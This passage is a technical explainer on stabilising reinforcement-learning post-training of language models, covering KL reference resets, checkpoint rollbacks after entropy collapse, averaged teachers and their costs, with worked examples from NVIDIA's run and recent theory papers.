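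For a single problem, the model that best trades off the reward against the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then under the penalty, training can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and $\beta=0.5$. The odds can then grow by a factor of 7.4, which limits the success rate to 7% however long training continues.

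A reset makes the improved model the new reference, so the same factor applies again:

| Resets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at which training settles | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% | 99.6% |

The penalty drops to zero at each reset and then grows again, so it limits how far the model can move between resets but not in total. Without resets, a penalty a quarter as strong would also lead to a 97% success rate, but it would leave the model freer to lose rare good answers along the way.

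### Reference resets in a long training run

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours that used these resets repeatedly. The run trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. It used a version of GRPO with a small KL penalty ($\beta=0.0001$) and a sampling temperature of 1.2.

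The team watched validation scores and the divergence from the reference model. When scores fell sharply or stopped improving, they copied a recent version of the model into the reference and cleared the optimizer. The work took eight stages:

1. The model improved on four of the five kinds of problem, then became unstable, and its validation scores fell.
2. After a reset, training resumed with the same settings, and the scores rose again.
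3. The team added the instruction-following problems. Eventually the model began repeating answers without stopping.
4. In stages four and five, a penalty for failing to stop fixed this, but the gains levelled off.
5. In stages six and seven, the team reset twice and doubled the number of samples per problem from 16 to 32. The scores improved again.
6. In stage eight, they returned to 16 samples and doubled the maximum length of a response, which brought small gains on hard mathematics and larger ones elsewhere.

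By the end, average scores had risen by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from following the required answer format, which the starting model often ignored.

Stage two gives the clearest evidence for resets because the other settings stayed the same. Extending stage one without a reset led to a sharp drop on Codeforces, a test of competitive programming, while the run with a reset continued to improve. But a reset changes both the reference model and the optimizer, and the team did not test them separately. Because $\beta$ was so small, clearing the optimizer may have mattered as much as replacing the reference. The penalty did have some effect, since it slowed the loss of entropy in another comparison.

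NVIDIA also found that a higher sampling temperature only delays entropy collapse. At a temperature of 0.6, early training became unstable, with drops in both the reward and the score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. A temperature of 1.2 worked better both early and late in the run, but entropy still declined steadily.

Training can cancel out the effect of a fixed sampling temperature. In the two-token example used for policy reheating, a temperature of 1.2 changed probabilities of 98% and 2% to 96.2% and 3.8%. If training then widens the gap between the tokens' raw scores by 20%, sampling at 1.2 returns the probabilities to 98% and 2%.

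### The theory of coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why a weak penalty towards a fixed reference can fail. They define a model's coverage as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of best possible answers to problem $x$. This is the average number of attempts needed to find a best answer, so lower values are better.

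Average reward can rise while coverage gets worse. Suppose a problem has an excellent answer worth 1, a decent one worth 0.9 and a bad one worth 0. Applying the basic policy-gradient update with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1 gives:

| Updates | Excellent | Decent | Bad | Average reward | Attempts to find the excellent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 60% | 35% | 0.59 | 20 |
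| 5 | 3.8% | 85% | 11% | 0.80 | 27 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 91% | 6% | 0.85 | 33 |

The model comes to favor the decent answer because each update strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. The excellent answer would eventually recover, but slowly, because its advantage is now small and the model rarely produces it.

Huang and colleagues prove that training can make the best answers much harder to find. On a problem they construct, the base model finds a best answer in six attempts or fewer on average. During training, the number of attempts grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining gap to the highest possible reward. The time needed to close the gap grows at least as fast. This happens even with exact gradients, and with any strength of penalty towards the base model. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-perfect model is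 too weak to preserve the best answer during training.

Repeated resets avoid the problem because they allow a strong penalty. Each stretch of training makes a small, well-controlled improvement, and the improvements add up. If every stretch comes close enough to its own optimum, the remaining gap after $T$ stretches is at most

$$\frac{\log(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}})}{\eta T}$$

where $\eta=1/\beta$. With $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}=6$ and $\eta=1$, 25 stretches bring the gap below 0.1. On most problems, the model also stays at least half as likely as the base model to give a best answer.

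The conditions for these guarantees are hard to meet in practice. In the same example, each stretch would have to end with a divergence from its optimum of no more than about one millionth, and "most problems" means at least 76% of them. The full results on computation also assume that training adjusts a simple layer on top of fixed features.

The construction also needs partial credit. If a single problem has only right and wrong answers, the average reward is the chance of a right answer, so it can't rise while coverage gets worse. But in a real loop with many problems, the average can rise while the model stops solving hard problems that it used to solve occasionally.

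The theory supports combining frequent resets with a strong penalty, about as large as the maximum reward. NVIDIA's penalty was thousands of times weaker, so its run does not test this combination. Huang and colleagues note that the DeepSeek training procedures also reset their reference models, and that the Kimi models' training does so implicitly.

### Rolling back after entropy collapses

If the model has already collapsed, a reference reset is a mistake because it keeps the damaged weights. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint discards them. In Lin's runs on programming tasks, further training succeeded from the checkpoint before the collapse and failed from the one after it.

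Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, automate the decision. They trained a 9B model to research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per attempt. Entropy normally falls as a model becomes more confident, so their rule also requires the reward to stop improving. Let $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ be the average entropy and answer score over the last $w$ updates. The rule triggers when

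$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

for several checks in a row, where $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are thresholds. The score leaves out bonuses and penalties for behaviour, such as the penalty for repeated searches, so these can't disguise a plateau.

When the rule triggered, the team restored the weights and the optimizer from the step 20 checkpoint. Resuming with the same settings would probably have led to the same collapse, so they also raised the entropy bonus and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the validation score at step 25 was higher than in the original run.

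This was one rollback in one run, and the three changes were made at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The resumed model scored 42.3% in a validation test that allowed 75 rounds of tool use but 35.7% in the final evaluation, which allowed 50. If the original run's validation tests allowed fewer than 75 rounds, that would account for some of the measured gain.

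A rollback discards the training done since the checkpoint. In this run, generating the attempts took about 25 minutes per step, so repeating five steps took roughly two hours, not counting the updates. That is a small loss compared with continuing to train a collapsed model. If validation scores have fallen and the penalty has also become restrictive, it makes sense to roll back first and then use the restored checkpoint as the new reference.

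### Generating data with an average of past models

An averaged teacher tries to prevent instability instead of repairing it. The loop keeps a second set of weights, $\bar\theta$, and moves it slightly towards the current model's weights, $\theta$, after each update:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\mu\bar\theta+(1-\mu)\theta$$

The averaged model generates the training data for the current model, so a sudden bad update has little immediate effect on the next batch.

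A larger $\mu$ makes the average more stable but slower to follow the current model. With $\mu=0.9$, the average fluctuates 23% as much as the current model when the weights vary randomly around a steady value, but it lags nine updates behind when they move steadily in a useful direction. With $\mu=0.5$, it fluctuates 58% as much and lags by one update.

Averaging can't supply new knowledge, however. An average of past models contains no outside information and will reproduce any mistake they share.

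### What each operation costs and when to use it

| Operation | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Training on the whole pool again | Other abilities have declined, or early data was faulty |
| Reference reset | Copying the weights, about 14 GB for a 7B model | Divergence is high and progress has stopped, but the model is still healthy |
| Rollback | The discarded steps, and storage for checkpoints | Accuracy or entropy has collapsed |
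| Averaged teacher | Memory for a second copy of the weights | Scores swing from one update to the next |

Checkpoints must include the optimizer's state as well as the weights if a rollback is to restore both. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full 32-bit checkpoint of a 7B model takes about 84 GB. Keeping only the last few full checkpoints and the one with the best validation score limits the storage needed.

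Developers should check pass@k and performance on the unrelated tasks before resetting the reference model, because after the reset the penalty no longer pulls the model towards the old reference. They should also keep the original base model and include it in every later comparison. Otherwise, each reset could look harmless while the model drifts a long way in total.
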